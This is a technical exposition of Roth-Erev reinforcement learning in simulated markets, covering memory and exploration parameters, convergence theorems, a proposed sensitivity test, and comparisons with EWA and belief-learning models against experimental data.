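
### How long an agent remembers

With a recency parameter r above zero, the total propensity levels off at the average profit divided by r. For a seller who earns 6 per round, that is 60 if r is 0.10 and 6,000 if r is 0.001. From then on, an average payoff equals a fraction r of the total. The weight of any one payoff halves in about 7 rounds at r = 0.10 and in about 693 rounds at r = 0.001.

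Whether seven rounds is a short memory depends on how many prices the trader has to compare. If she spreads her choices evenly over 30 prices, she returns to each one about every 30 rounds. By then, only 4 per cent of a payoff's weight is left at r = 0.10, compared with 74 per cent at r = 0.01. Refining the price grid without lowering r therefore makes it harder for traders to tell good prices from bad ones.

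### What exploration costs

When only one price ever sells, experimentation leaves each of the other prices with a probability of e/(K − 1). At e = 0.20, this exploration floor is 5 per cent with five prices but only 0.7 per cent with 30.

The loss is more complicated when several prices sell, because each of them feeds the others. Write f for the floor e/(K − 1), u_k for the average payoff of price k, and M for the trader's average profit over all her choices. In the long run, forgetting removes p_k M from the propensity of price k each round. Payoffs add (1 − e) p_k u_k from the price's own sales and f (M − p_k u_k) from sales at other prices. Setting the two equal gives

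p_k = f M / [M − (1 − e − f) u_k]

The probabilities must add up to 1, which fixes M. The formula describes average behaviour when r is small enough for random variation to even out. It does not contain r, so memory length affects how quickly and smoothly a trader reaches this mixture of prices but hardly affects the mixture itself.

Suppose the seller with a unit cost of 10 can charge 12, 14, 16, 18 or 20, but a rival's price stops anyone from paying her more than 16. Her profits at those prices are 2, 4, 6, 0 and 0.

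| e | Share of days she asks 16 | Average profit | Shortfall from the best possible profit of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.92 | 5.70 | 5% |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 4.85 | 19% |
| 0.50 | 0.37 | 3.41 | 43% |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.40 | 60% |
| 1.00 | 0.14 | 1.88 | 69% |

At e = 0.20, the value that best fit people's behavior in the 1998 study, the seller gives up nearly a fifth of her profit for as long as the market stays the same. She asks 18 or 20 on a tenth of all days and never sells at either price.

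### When exploration pays

Suppose the price of a raw material rises, which raises her cost from 10 to 12 and her rivals' costs too. Buyers will now pay up to 18. The five prices earn 0, 2, 4, 6 and 0, so she should move from 16 to 18.

Without experimentation, she will almost certainly never ask 18 again. If she had started with propensities of 9, with r at 0.10 and e at 0, and sold at 16 for 100 days before the shock, the propensity for 18 would have shrunk to about 0.0002 out of a total of 60. It then keeps shrinking by a tenth a day, so the chance that she ever asks 18 again is about one in 20,000. She almost certainly keeps selling at 16 for a profit of 4 indefinitely.

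With e at 0.20 she asks 18 about once in 20 days. The wait is (K − 1)/e days, so it would be 145 days with 30 prices and 495 with 100. The local form of experimentation, which spreads the experimentation credit only to the neighbours of the chosen price, avoids this problem for small shocks. Each neighbour of the favourite price keeps a probability of about e/2, or 10 per cent, however long the list is, although the neighbours are closer together on a finer grid.

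Once she has tried 18, r determines how much the discovery changes her behaviour. The table assumes that she kept asking 16 after the shock until her total settled, so 18 has a probability of 0.05 just before the sale.

| r | Half-life of a payoff, in rounds | Settled total, in average profits | Probability of asking 18 after one sale at 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6.6 | 10 | 0.157 |
| 0.04 | 17 | 25 | 0.094 |
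| 0.01 | 69 | 100 | 0.061 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 1,000 | 0.051 |

If each day brought exactly its expected change, asking 18 would become more likely than asking 16 after about six weeks at r = 0.10, but only after more than a year at r = 0.01. However, at r = 0.10 the trader also responds strongly to flukes, so a single confused buyer could triple the probability of a price that normally fails. No single value of r suits both a stable market and a changing one, so modellers should choose it based on how often they expect shocks.

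### Where the basic rule is heading

Set r and e to zero, and the total propensity grows for ever. To see where this leads, let Q be the total. If the trader chooses price k, with probability p_k, that probability rises by u_k (1 − p_k)/(Q + u_k). If she chooses another price j, it falls by p_k u_j/(Q + u_j). Weight each change by its chance of happening, and suppose Q is large compared with a single payoff. The expected change in p_k is then approximately

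p_k (u_k − M) / Q

where M is again the average payoff over all her choices. Hopkins and Posch (2003), in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning*, give this result with an error of the order of 1/Q².

The numerator is the replicator equation, which biologists use to model a population whose members follow different behaviours. Each behaviour's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. Here the shares are one trader's probabilities.

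The denominator, Q, slows learning over time. Q grows by about M each round, so after n rounds it is about Mn, and a payoff in round 100 shifts the choice probabilities about ten times as much as an equal payoff in round 1,000. In a game, each player also has her own Q, which grows faster the more she earns. Hopkins and Posch therefore use John Maynard Smith's variant of the replicator equation, which divides the growth rate by the average payoff.

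When an agent chooses between two prices that always pay 10 and 9, both with a starting propensity of 10, each propensity grows on average at a rate proportional to its size times its payoff. The worse price's propensity therefore grows as the 0.9 power of the better one's, and the odds in favour of the better price grow only as about the tenth root of the number of rounds. On this average path, the probability of choosing the better price is 0.60 after 100 rounds, 0.66 after 1,000, 0.80 after a million and 0.95 after about 6.5 trillion.

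The speed of learning depends on the ratio of the payoffs, not the difference between them. If the trader paid a fee of 8 each round and counted it in her reward, the payoffs would be 2 and 1. Starting from propensities of 2 each, she would choose the better price with probability 0.97 after 1,000 rounds, even though the prices still differ by 1. A modeller who leaves fixed costs out of the reward therefore unintentionally slows learning a great deal. Erev and Roth's practice of subtracting the smallest possible payoff removes such constants, which is one good reason to follow it.

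Single runs also stray far from the average path. If both prices paid 10, the process would be a Pólya urn. The urn starts with one black and one red ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The share of black balls soon settles, and the textbook *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) shows that the first few draws largely determine where. Every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

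Raising the starting propensities from 10 to 90 reduces the standard deviation of the final share from 0.29 to 0.11, because no early payoff can then change the odds much.

When one price pays 10 and the other 9, the better price's advantage has to overcome this early luck. One can treat the two propensities as populations that grow independently and compare their sizes. By this calculation, about a third of traders still favour the worse price after 1,000 rounds, and about a fifth after a million. A modeller who saw this in a simulation might suspect a programming error or conclude that the two prices were equally good.

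### What the theorems establish

*A behavioral learning process in games* (Laslier, Topol and Walliser, 2001) studies the basic rule under the name cumulative proportional reinforcement. It proves that when one person chooses among risky options, the rule converges almost surely, meaning with probability one, to the option with the highest expected payoff, which here is the better price.

The same result applies to a clinical trial scheme published by Durham and colleagues in 1998 and described by Hopkins and Posch. Doctors choose each patient's treatment by drawing a ball from an urn, and add another ball of that type if the treatment works. This is the basic rule with payoffs of 1 and 0, and in the limit patients receive only the treatment with the highest success rate.

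Games are harder because each player's payoffs change as the others learn. Laslier and colleagues proved that in a two-player game the rule has a positive probability of converging to any strict pure Nash equilibrium, in which each player uses a single action and would do worse by changing it alone. They also identified some mixed equilibria that the rule converges to with probability zero.

Beggs (2005), in *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning*, added results for games in which every player uses the rule:

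- Players stop using dominated strategies, meaning those that do worse than some alternative whatever the others do. They then stop using strategies that become dominated once the first ones are gone.
- In two-player constant-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, average payoffs converge to what each player would get in equilibrium.
- The strategies themselves converge in such games if the equilibrium is unique and is either pure or, in a game with two actions each, mixed.

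A trade in a double auction makes both sides better off, so the game is not constant-sum, and only the result about dominated strategies carries over directly.

Hopkins and Posch proved that, in finite games of any size, the basic rule has zero probability of converging to a point that is not a Nash equilibrium. It also has zero probability of converging to an equilibrium that is linearly unstable under Maynard Smith's equation, meaning that a small deviation from it grows. The proof requires payoffs to be positive and bounded, and every action to start with a positive propensity.

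Hopkins and Posch also showed that earlier proofs, including those of Arthur and of Laslier and colleagues, had gaps because they relied on a theorem that does not apply where each player uses only one action. They thought the earlier conclusions were right, but the gaps can matter. In one game, both players always earn 2 from one action and 1 from the other. A version of Arthur's model that rescales each agent's total to C times the number of rounds can converge to the worse action if C is below 1. Its expected motion follows the same replicator equation as that of the basic rule, so learning rules with the same expected motion can converge to different outcomes.

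Their proof relies on a guarantee that recency removes: the player keeps trying a better action even after it has become rare. Under the basic rule, the action's propensity never shrinks and the total grows by at most a fixed amount each round, so the action's probability falls no faster than a constant divided by the number of rounds. Over time these probabilities add up to infinity, so the player keeps returning to the action and its propensity grows without limit. Once the propensity is large enough, the action's higher payoff outweighs the noise and its probability cannot fall to zero.

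With recency and no experimentation, the propensity of an unused action shrinks geometrically. The probabilities of choosing it then have a finite sum, so the player may never try it again, as in the seller's one chance in 20,000.

Convergence to a pure equilibrium is certain in some classes of game. Hopkins and Posch proved it for rescaled partnership games, in which both players' payoffs become identical after simple changes of scale. Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, proved it for a game closer to a market. Several players each choose whether to enter a market. Staying out pays a fixed amount, and entering pays more only if the number of entrants is below the market's capacity. In the long run, some players always enter and the others never do.

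Duffy and Hopkins then tested the prediction on people in sessions of 100 rounds. Participants who saw only their own payoffs began to approach the predicted outcome only near the end. Telling them the payoff formula and the number of entrants made little difference. When they also saw each individual's choices, they sorted into entrants and non-entrants much sooner, although the learning models in the study predicted no such effect. A market in which traders know little may therefore need about 100 rounds before long-run theory begins to describe it, even when each trader has only two actions.

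Long-run play also depends on what the agent credits. Laslier and Walliser (2002), in *A Reinforcement Learning Process in Extensive Form Games*, studied games in which players move in turn and see earlier moves. They proved that play converges with probability one to the path of the subgame-perfect equilibrium if each player keeps a propensity for each action at each decision point and credits only the actions she took. They could not prove this for players who keep propensities for complete plans.

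In their example, the first player can stop, which gives both players 3, or continue. If she continues, the second player chooses either 1 for both players or 4 for her and 2 for himself. When she stops, a second player who credits complete plans adds 3 to whichever plan he had drawn, though the plan did not affect the payoff. These rewards build up his total and slow his learning when he does have to choose. The same effect slows the simulated responders in the 1995 ultimatum game. In a market with several stages, such as day-ahead bidding followed by balancing, the programmer should credit each stage's action separately and only when the trader reaches that stage.

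More recent work has tightened the proofs, but the rule converges no faster. *Convergence in Models with Bounded Expected Relative Hazard Rates* (2012) proves convergence to the best action by a different route. *Quantitative limit theorems for generalized Pólya urns* (2026) gives explicit rates of convergence, but it mainly covers urns in which every draw adds the same total number of balls. Prices with unequal profits break that condition, since a sale for 10 adds more to the total than a sale for 9. The rough calculation with the tenth root is therefore more useful for a trader.

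### How recency and experimentation change the limit

With recency alone, learning never slows below a rate of about r. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) restates a 1997 theorem by Börgers and Sarin that, under a related rule with a constant step size, play closely follows the replicator equation over any fixed period as the step becomes very small. The theorem does not extend to unlimited time, when the outcome can be quite different. Hopkins and Posch report Arthur's result that, with a constant step size, a single decision-maker has a positive probability of settling permanently on any suboptimal action.

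The chance of locking in to the worse price depends heavily on r. With prices that pay 10 and 9, equal starting odds, a settled total propensity and no experimentation, a standard approximation gives a chance of about one in four for r = 0.10 and about one in 30,000 for r = 0.01. Locking in takes a few hundred rounds at r = 0.10, so it would easily happen within an ordinary simulation.

The outcome can also change long after a simulation seems to have settled. In *Time to absorption in discounted reinforcement models*, Pemantle and Skyrms studied models that discount the past and must eventually fall into a trap, a state they cannot leave, focusing on cases where the same model without discounting would settle elsewhere. As the discount rate approaches zero, the time taken to reach the trap grows exponentially in one over the rate.

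In one model, each person invites two others to a joint activity every round, and pairs who have met before are more likely to meet again. With any discounting of past meetings, the population must eventually split into closed groups of three, four or five. In simulations with six people, discounting the past by 40 per cent each round always produced two groups of three. At 20 per cent, all six were still connected after several thousand rounds.

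Pemantle and Skyrms say that this conflict between their simulations and an easily proved theorem was one of their main reasons for writing the paper. The constant in the exponent depends on the model. If the wait were exactly exp(1/r) rounds, it would be about 22,000 rounds at r = 0.10 and 485 million at r = 0.05. Two modellers with slightly different values of r could then run their programs correctly and still report opposite results for the same market.

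Experimentation removes the traps, since every price keeps a positive probability. The trader's choice probabilities no longer converge to a single best price. With recency, they fluctuate around the mixture given by the formula for p_k, and a larger r makes the fluctuations larger. Without recency, they approach the same mixture in ever smaller steps.

Hopkins (2002), in *Two Competing Models of How People Learn in Games*, found a similar result for games. He compared reinforcement learning with experimentation to stochastic fictitious play, a form of belief learning with some randomness in the responses. The expected motion of both follows a disturbed form of the replicator equation, so in many games they behave alike in the long run. They differ mainly in speed. Duffy and Hopkins note that stochastic fictitious play learns much faster because its players respond more sharply to differences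 in payoff. A modeller therefore cannot tell from long-run behaviour which of the two describes real traders, and in a market with frequent shocks the difference in speed may matter more than the long-run similarity.

A cruder way to keep agents learning is to reduce their accumulated rewards periodically. Todd, Steinert-Threlkeld and Potts (2020) did this in *Learning Compositional Negation in Populations of Roth-Erev and Neural Agents*, where Roth-Erev agents had to invent a shared language and got stuck on poor conventions as rewards piled up. Every 1,000 learning events, they reduced all accumulated rewards by the same proportion, so that new rewards counted for more. Communication got briefly worse after each reset and soon recovered, and they report that resetting often helped agents escape these conventions. A market modeller could do the same at the start of each trading season, but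 would have to justify the timing.

### Evidence from simulated markets

In *Discrete Double Auctions with Artificial Adaptive Agents*, Koesrindartoto (2002) studied whether learning or market structure explains the high efficiency of double auctions with human traders. He used an electricity auction with discriminatory pricing, in which artificial traders chose their prices with a Roth-Erev rule, and varied the market's capacity and the experimentation parameter. At every level of capacity, changing the experimentation parameter had a substantial and systematic effect on efficiency.

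When Tesfatsion varied e from 0 to 1 under the original rule, the loss of efficiency ranged from 0 to 80 per cent. The seller's shortfall in the earlier example, which reached 69 per cent at e = 1, has the same cause. The effect is larger in an auction because a trade needs a sensible offer from both sides. If buyers and sellers each spent a fifth of their rounds on hopeless prices, about 36 per cent of the possible pairings would fail.

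The range of 0 to 80 per cent overstates the danger, because it includes values of e that no careful modeller would choose, at which traders learn nothing or learn backwards. But even at e = 0.20 the seller in the example loses about 19 per cent, more than many of the differences between market designs that such simulations are meant to detect.

Tesfatsion contrasts these losses with results under the modified rule, where she describes efficiency as close to 100 per cent in every treatment of the 2001 study. That overstates efficiency in the short tuned runs. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of changing the update formula, because the parameter e plays a different role in each rule.

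Memory length matters in a different way when traders can choose between markets. *Emergence of Cooperative Long-term Market Loyalty in Double Auction Markets* (Alorić, Sollich and colleagues, 2015) simulates traders who can buy or sell at either of two double auctions. The traders draw their bids and asks at random and learn only which market to use and whether to buy or sell. One market's pricing favours buyers and the other's favours sellers.

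Their learning rule is a relative of Roth and Erev's. Each action has a score, and every round all scores shrink by a fraction r. The trader then adds r times her payoff to the score of the action she chose, so a score is a weighted average of past payoffs instead of a running total. The rule has no experimentation share, and she chooses with the exponential formula, whose intensity of choice is one divided by the temperature.

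With r at 0.1 and an intensity of 3.45, the traders remained one population with weak preferences. At an intensity of 7.14, they split into four groups, each of which mostly bought or mostly sold at one market. Two of the groups chose the side that the market's price favoured and earned more per trade. The other two accepted worse prices but traded more often, and without them the first two would have had no one to trade with. Traders earned more on average when the population was divided.

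Loyalty therefore appears once traders respond sharply enough to payoffs, and memory length determines how long it lasts. A trader's scores fluctuate over about 1/r rounds, but the time she stays in her group seems to grow exponentially with 1/r. Traders with long memories can look permanently attached to a market even though they would eventually switch.

Memory can also affect the threshold if the modeller uses running totals with exponential choice, as many Roth-Erev models do. Halving r then doubles the settled propensities, which doubles the effective intensity of choice if the temperature is fixed. A population at 3.45 would move to 6.9, close to the value at which Alorić and colleagues saw the split. Someone who varied r in such a model might conclude that long memories make traders loyal, when the cause was the unadjusted temperature. Multiplying each new payoff by r, as Alorić and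 colleagues do, prevents this confusion.

### A sensitivity test

The parameters interact, so a test should vary them in combination. Changing one at a time from a single starting point can miss most of the problem. How long a trader waits before retrying a neglected price depends on e and K, and whether she still remembers that price's results depends on r and K. The influence of s(1) depends on r and on the length of the run.

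| Parameter | Values to try | What the range checks |
|---|---|---|
| r | 0.01, 0.05, 0.15 | Memories with half-lives from about 69 rounds to about 4 |
| e | 0.02, 0.10, 0.30 | Exploration from almost none to the upper limit of the human fit |
| s(1) | 1, 9, 100 | Hasty, typical and slow starts |
| K | 10, 30, 100, over the same range of prices | The fineness of the grid |
| Run length | 100, 1,000 and 10,000 rounds | Early, middle and late learning |

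The first four rows give 81 combinations. All their values of r, e and s(1) lie within the ranges that fitted people's choices well in the 1998 study, so a modeller can't dismiss an awkward result by saying that the traders' parameters are unrealistic for people. Comparing the three run lengths requires no extra simulation, because a single run of 10,000 rounds can record results at all three points. With 100 runs per combination, the test takes 81 million rounds of trading, which is modest for most simulated auctions.

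The procedure is then as follows.

1. Run every combination with the same 100 sets of random numbers, so that differences come from the parameters. Under the modified rule, leave out the nine combinations in which e is above its bound of r(K − 1).

2. Add a control in which traders learn nothing. Under the original rule, setting e to (K − 1)/K with equal starting propensities does this without any new code. Any result that also appears in the control comes from the market's structure and the price list.

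3. Record the outcome of the last round and the average over all rounds so far. Last-round figures leave out what traders lost while they were learning, and averages can hide whether they have settled. In the example with payoffs of 10 and 9, the better price has a probability of 0.66 in round 1,000 but accounts for only 63 per cent of all choices up to then. The gap is much wider in markets where most early offers fail.

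4. Report the spread across runs along with the mean. If a quarter of the runs lock in to a poor price and the rest find the best one, the mean describes none of them. A histogram of final prices shows this at once.

5. Repeat a few combinations with a change of costs halfway through. Settings that look best in a fixed market, with e close to zero, are often the ones that fail to adapt.

6. For each claim the study makes, count the combinations in which it holds. If sellers have the advantage in all 81, the learning parameters do not matter for that claim. If they have it only where r is above 0.05, the claim is about traders with short memories, and the modeller needs evidence that the real traders have them.

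## How well the rule predicts people compared with rival models

Economists have compared the Roth-Erev rule with rival models on recorded choices many times since 1998, and it has rarely predicted those choices clearly better than all its rivals. How much that counts against the rule depends on which version they tested and how much information the rival models used.

### Fitting, predicting and scoring

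A learning model with many parameters can fit almost any data, so a fair test compares its predictions with choices left out of the fitting. These may be later rounds of the same games or, as in the 1998 study, whole games.

Ichimura and Bracht (2001), in *Estimation of Learning Models on Experimental Game Data*, distinguish two ways of making predictions. In next-round prediction, the researcher feeds the model a player's actual history up to, say, round 20, compares its prediction with her choice in round 21, and repeats this for every round. In whole-path simulation, the model gets only the starting conditions and simulated players generate the history, so an early mistake can distort everything that follows. An agent-based market is a whole-path simulation, so accurate next-round prediction is not enough to recommend a model for one.

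Models are usually scored by squared error and likelihood. If a model gives action A a probability of 0.8, the squared error is 0.04 when the player chooses A and 0.64 when she chooses B. Giving two actions even odds in every round scores 0.25, so a useful model must average below that. Scores based on averages over blocks of rounds, like those in the 1998 study, are far smaller because averaging removes most of the chance variation.

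Likelihood is the probability that a model assigns to the whole record of choices, so a single choice that the model considered nearly impossible can make it tiny, and one that the model ruled out makes it zero. Shachat and Swarthout had this problem with a game in which each player can take a safe payoff of 1 or gamble on getting 2 or nothing. In two pairs, one player settled on the safe option while the other kept gambling. A rival model that Shachat and Swarthout wanted to test gave those safe choices a probability near zero whatever its parameters, so they left it out of that part of the study.

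### Belief learning and EWA

The comparison left out experience-weighted attraction (EWA), which combines reinforcement with belief learning. The usual belief learner forecasts her opponents' actions from how often they chose each one in the past, and favours the action that would earn the most on average against that forecast. Economists call this model fictitious play if she weights all past rounds equally, and Cournot learning if she expects her opponents to repeat their last actions.

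Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, showed that belief learning and reinforcement learning are special cases of a single formula. Each action k has an attraction A_k, which plays the part of a propensity. After round t, the player updates

N(t) = ρ N(t − 1) + 1

A_k(t) = [φ N(t − 1) A_k(t − 1) + w_k π_k(t)] / N(t)

and then chooses action k with a probability proportional to exp(λA_k). Here π_k(t) is what action k earned in round t or would have earned if she had chosen it. The weight w_k is 1 for the chosen action and δ for all the others. N(t) measures accumulated experience, which fades at a rate set by ρ, and λ is one divided by the temperature. The symbol φ is a trap for anyone moving between papers. In EWA it is the share of an old attraction that a player keeps, so a φ of 0.9 corresponds to a recency parameter r of 0.10.

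With δ = 0, ρ = 0 and N(0) = 1, N stays at 1 and the update reduces to

A_k(t) = φ A_k(t − 1) + payoff, if she chose k

A_k(t) = φ A_k(t − 1), if she did not

EWA's reinforcement case uses the Roth-Erev update with recency and no experimentation. But its choice step is exponential, so EWA does not contain the three-parameter Roth-Erev rule, and a test that rejects the reinforcement case does not directly reject that rule.

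With δ = 1 and ρ = φ, and starting attractions that match some initial forecast, each attraction is a weighted average of what the action would have earned against the opponents' past play, which equals the expected payoff that a belief learner calculates. Suppose the seller with a unit cost of 10 learns each evening the most that any buyer would have paid, and this was 18 on six days out of ten and 16 on the other four. Asking 18 would have earned 8 on six days and nothing on the other four, an average of 4.8. A forecaster who expects a buyer at 18 with probability 0.6 calculates the same 4.8, so the seller can behave as if she had beliefs without forming any.

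The weight δ determines what the seller learns from a single day. The table shows the credit each price receives if she asks 16, sells for a profit of 6, and then learns that a buyer would have paid 18.

| Price | Reinforcement learning (δ = 0) | EWA with δ = 0.5 | Belief learning (δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 14 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 16 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 18 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

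Camerer and Ho fitted the parameters to part of each of three experimental data sets and predicted the rest. Their estimates of δ were generally around 0.5, so a missed payoff counted about half as much as a received one. Their estimates of φ were between about 0.8 and 1, and those of ρ ranged from 0 to φ. They generally rejected both special cases in favour of EWA, although belief models did better in some constant-sum games.

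A δ of 0.5 in EWA means that people use information about the payoffs of options they did not choose, which a Roth-Erev trader ignores. Whether real traders have that information depends on the market. If a seller learns only her own profit, she cannot calculate what her other options would have earned, and researchers must make an assumption about those payoffs to compute EWA.

### Asking players what they expect

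Belief learning is usually at a disadvantage in these comparisons because researchers do not observe beliefs and have to calculate them from past play. In *Comparing Learning Models with Ideal Micro-Experimental Data Sets*, Nyarko and Schotter (2000) asked players for their beliefs directly. New York University students played a constant-sum game with two actions, Green and Red, for 60 rounds. Before each choice, they wrote down how likely they thought the opponent was to play each colour, and they earned more for accurate forecasts. A "stated beliefs" model then predicted each choice from the expected payoffs implied by the player's forecast.

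The table shows the average squared error for individual choices. The first two experiments had 28 players each. The third had 26 and tested whether asking for forecasts changed how people played.

| Model | Same opponent throughout | New opponent each round | Same opponent, no forecasts asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated beliefs | 0.126 | 0.121 | none |
| EWA | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.207 |
| Belief learning with a fitted memory | 0.206 | 0.182 | 0.216 |
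| Fictitious play | 0.228 | 0.198 | 0.222 |
| Basic Roth-Erev rule | 0.247 | 0.235 | 0.243 |

The Roth-Erev rule predicted choices barely better than even odds would. Players switched colours often, but the rule, EWA and fictitious play all produced nearly flat predictions that did not follow the switches. Only the players' stated beliefs changed as abruptly as their choices. In Nyarko and Schotter's individual scores for the first experiment, stated beliefs predicted better than the Roth-Erev rule for all 28 players and better than EWA for 23, although their text gives 20 and 22.

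The rule's poor result is less damaging than it looks, for two reasons. Nyarko and Schotter used the basic rule, without recency or experimentation, and their printed formula omits Erev and Roth's step of subtracting the smallest payoff. One player's payoffs were 3, 5 and 6, so in this version her worst result still strengthened an action half as much as her best. The stated-beliefs model also uses a new measurement of the player's beliefs just before each choice, information that no simulated trader can have. Among the models that a programmer could build, the best improved on the rule by 0.04 to 0.07. The experiment is stronger evidence that people act on forecasts than that economists know how people form them.

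### Contests across many games

*Predicting How People Play Games: A Simple Dynamic Model of Choice* (Sarin and Vahid, 1999) presents another rival model and uses the same twelve games as Erev and Roth. The player in this model estimates the payoff from each action and always picks the action with the highest estimate. She then moves that estimate a fraction of the way towards the payoff she received. This fraction is the model's only parameter. She forms no beliefs about her opponent and does not need to know the payoff table, so she uses as little information as a Roth-Erev agent.

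The next table gives the errors for block averages over the twelve games, with all models fitted to the same data. The last column shows each error as the typical gap between the predicted and observed frequency of an action.

| Model | Parameters | Squared error × 100 | Typical gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-parameter Roth-Erev rule | 3 | 0.59 | 7.7 |
| Fictitious play with random choice | 4 | 0.71 | 8.4 |
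| Sarin and Vahid's model | 1 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
| Basic Roth-Erev rule | 1 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0 | 3.57 | 18.9 |

Sarin and Vahid's model and the basic rule predicted each game about equally well (1.01 and 1.02) when their parameters were fitted to the other eleven games. A model in which players always choose the action they think is best thus predicts these data as well as one in which they choose at random in proportion to propensities. This removes some of the support for proportional choice, but not for learning from one's own payoffs, which both models assume.

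The best value of Sarin and Vahid's parameter ranged from 0.004 to 0.979 across games. In some games people seem to average over hundreds of rounds, and in others they seem to react to little but the last one. A single value for all twelve games hides this variation, and there is no reason to expect a market to match the average.

Erev and colleagues tested how well models predict new games, using 40 randomly drawn games. They fitted each model to 30 games and tested it on the other ten, each of which nine pairs of people had played. They scored each model by the number of observed pairs whose average would predict a new pair equally well. This number is S² / (M − S²), where S² is the variance of people around the average behaviour in a game and M is the model's mean squared error. No forecast of one new pair can have an expected error below S², and the average of m earlier pairs has an expected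 error of S² + S²/m. Setting this equal to M and solving for m gives the formula.

| Model | Parameters | Error on the 30 fitted games | Equivalent observations, first 100 rounds | Equivalent observations, last 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 2 | 0.0223 | 37.4 | 12.7 |
| Stochastic fictitious play | 2 | 0.0239 | 9.8 | 16.3 |
| Normalized fictitious play | 2 | 0.0270 | 7.1 | 107.1 |
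| EWA | 5 | 0.0211 | 7.0 | 15.4 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0 | 0.0389 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

In normalized fictitious play, players respond less sharply when payoffs vary a lot. EWA fitted the 30 games best but predicted the new ones slightly worse than simpler models, as is usual for models with extra parameters. Reinforcement learning was strongest early on, when a market modeller most needs a learning model.

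The large numbers are less precise than they look because they come from dividing by a tiny difference. A rise of less than 1 per cent in the error of normalized fictitious play would cut its number from 107 to about 59. The numbers are most useful for weighting a model's prediction against observed data. Someone who has a model worth 37 observations and has also watched nine pairs play should give the model's prediction a weight of 37/(37 + 9), or about 0.8, and the observed average the rest.

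### Good forecasters that make poor simulated players

In *The Economics of Learning Models*, Ho, Camerer and Chong responded to the complaint that EWA has too many parameters with a self-tuning version that calculates most of them from the player's experience. The share of past experience that a player retains, φ, drops when her opponents' latest actions differ from their long-run pattern. If an opponent has split evenly between two actions overall but chose the same one in both of the last two rounds, φ falls from 1 to 0.75. The player also considers only missed payoffs at least as good as the one she received. Only λ is left to estimate. In tests on seven games, this version predicted behaviour in new games as well as the original.

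Chmura, Goerg and Selten (2012), in *Learning in experimental 2 × 2 games*, put self-tuning EWA and reinforcement learning through both kinds of test. They had data on 864 people who played one of twelve games, each with two actions per player, for 200 rounds against changing opponents. They added two models of their own:

- In impulse-matching learning, the action that would have paid more in a round gains the difference between the two payoffs, with losses counting double, and the player chooses in proportion to the totals.
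- In action-sampling learning, the player draws a random sample of her opponents' past actions and picks the best reply to it.

Self-tuning EWA predicted the next round best of the four models, with a mean score of 0.637 on a scale where even odds earn 0.5. That is equivalent to a squared error of about 0.18. Reinforcement learning came third and predicted no better than each game's average frequencies. Chmura and colleagues also tried the rule "repeat the last choice", which was right 74 per cent of the time but scored below even odds because it assigned a probability of 1 to the wrong choice in the other 26 per cent.

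Self-tuning EWA predicted people's next-round choices best, but in simulations of whole populations it and reinforcement learning were almost level, far behind the other two models. EWA's squared distance from the human data was 18 times that of impulse matching. In one game, people in one role chose Left 69 per cent of the time and people in the other role chose Up 8 per cent of the time. Simulated impulse matchers produced 57 and 6 per cent, reinforcement learners 35 and 12 per cent, and self-tuning EWA players almost exactly 50 per cent for both. EWA predicted well from real histories, but its simulated players learned from one another's nearly random play and so kept playing randomly. A market modeller who chose EWA for its next-round accuracy would therefore have simulated agents that behaved unlike the people in the experiments.

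This study again tested a weak version of reinforcement learning, the basic rule with starting propensities of zero, which lets the first few payoffs dominate. Impulse matching and action sampling also need information that traders often lack, since a player has to see her opponents' actions or know what the other choice would have paid.

### People playing against the algorithms

Fitting a model to data from past games shows how it responds to people who were playing against someone else. Shachat and Swarthout instead had people play against the models. They first fitted the three-parameter rule and EWA to games between humans. New pairs then played each other for 23 rounds, after which a computer running one of the models secretly replaced each person's opponent. The computer's scores had been updated since the first round, so its choices reflected the earlier play.

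One of the two games was a zero-sum game of pursuit and evasion, in which each player chooses Left two thirds of the time in equilibrium. The other was the game with the safe option. The more a person strayed from equilibrium, the further the computer's choices generally moved towards the best reply, and the relationship was nearly linear. The only exceptions were in one role of the pursuit game. Pairs of people showed no such pattern, so the algorithms responded to an opponent's bias more systematically than people did.

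The algorithms did not respond strongly enough to their human opponents' play to profit from it. When one person always took the safe payoff, the Roth-Erev algorithm chose the best reply only about 70 per cent of the time. In six comparisons of average winnings, the algorithms never earned significantly more than a human in the same role, and in two they earned less. People mostly played the same way against a computer as against a person.

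In simulated markets where one side is human, a Roth-Erev trader will therefore drift in the right direction when a rival makes a persistent mistake, but a modeller should not expect it to take much money from that rival. However, the payoffs in Shachat and Swarthout's games were fairly flat, so even a large change in behaviour would have earned little. The same weak response might earn more in a market where the right price is worth several times the wrong one.

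### The case for keeping the rule

Erev and colleagues consider it more useful to measure how well each model approximates behaviour than to test whether it is true, because enough data will reject any simple model. By this measure, all the learning models they tested were much closer to one another than any was to equilibrium. They report similar findings for the 1998 reinforcement models but do not print the scores. This partly answers the objection that they tested a different rule from the one used in most markets.

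Over all 500 rounds, the reinforcement model did as well as the best version of fictitious play while using less information. Players in the 40 games knew the payoff table and saw every choice their opponents made. Fictitious play used this information, and the reinforcement model did not. Erev and colleagues also point to successes of related models in bargaining, coordination, public goods and signalling games. They care about this breadth because someone designing a new market has no earlier data from it.

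This is good support for simple reinforcement learning as a first guess, but weaker support for using the rule in electricity markets, where modellers mostly use it. Erev and colleagues note that differences between learning models become much more apparent when people get limited feedback and when rare outcomes matter. Electricity markets have both, so the near-ties in games with full information may not carry over.

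### Why the contests are hard to judge

Salmon (2001), in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, simulated players who followed a known learning rule, then applied four statistical methods that researchers use to identify such rules. With all four, he had difficulty identifying which rule had produced the data. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Learning and Equilibrium*, a survey of the theory, give his finding as one reason for saying little about the rules that others have estimated.

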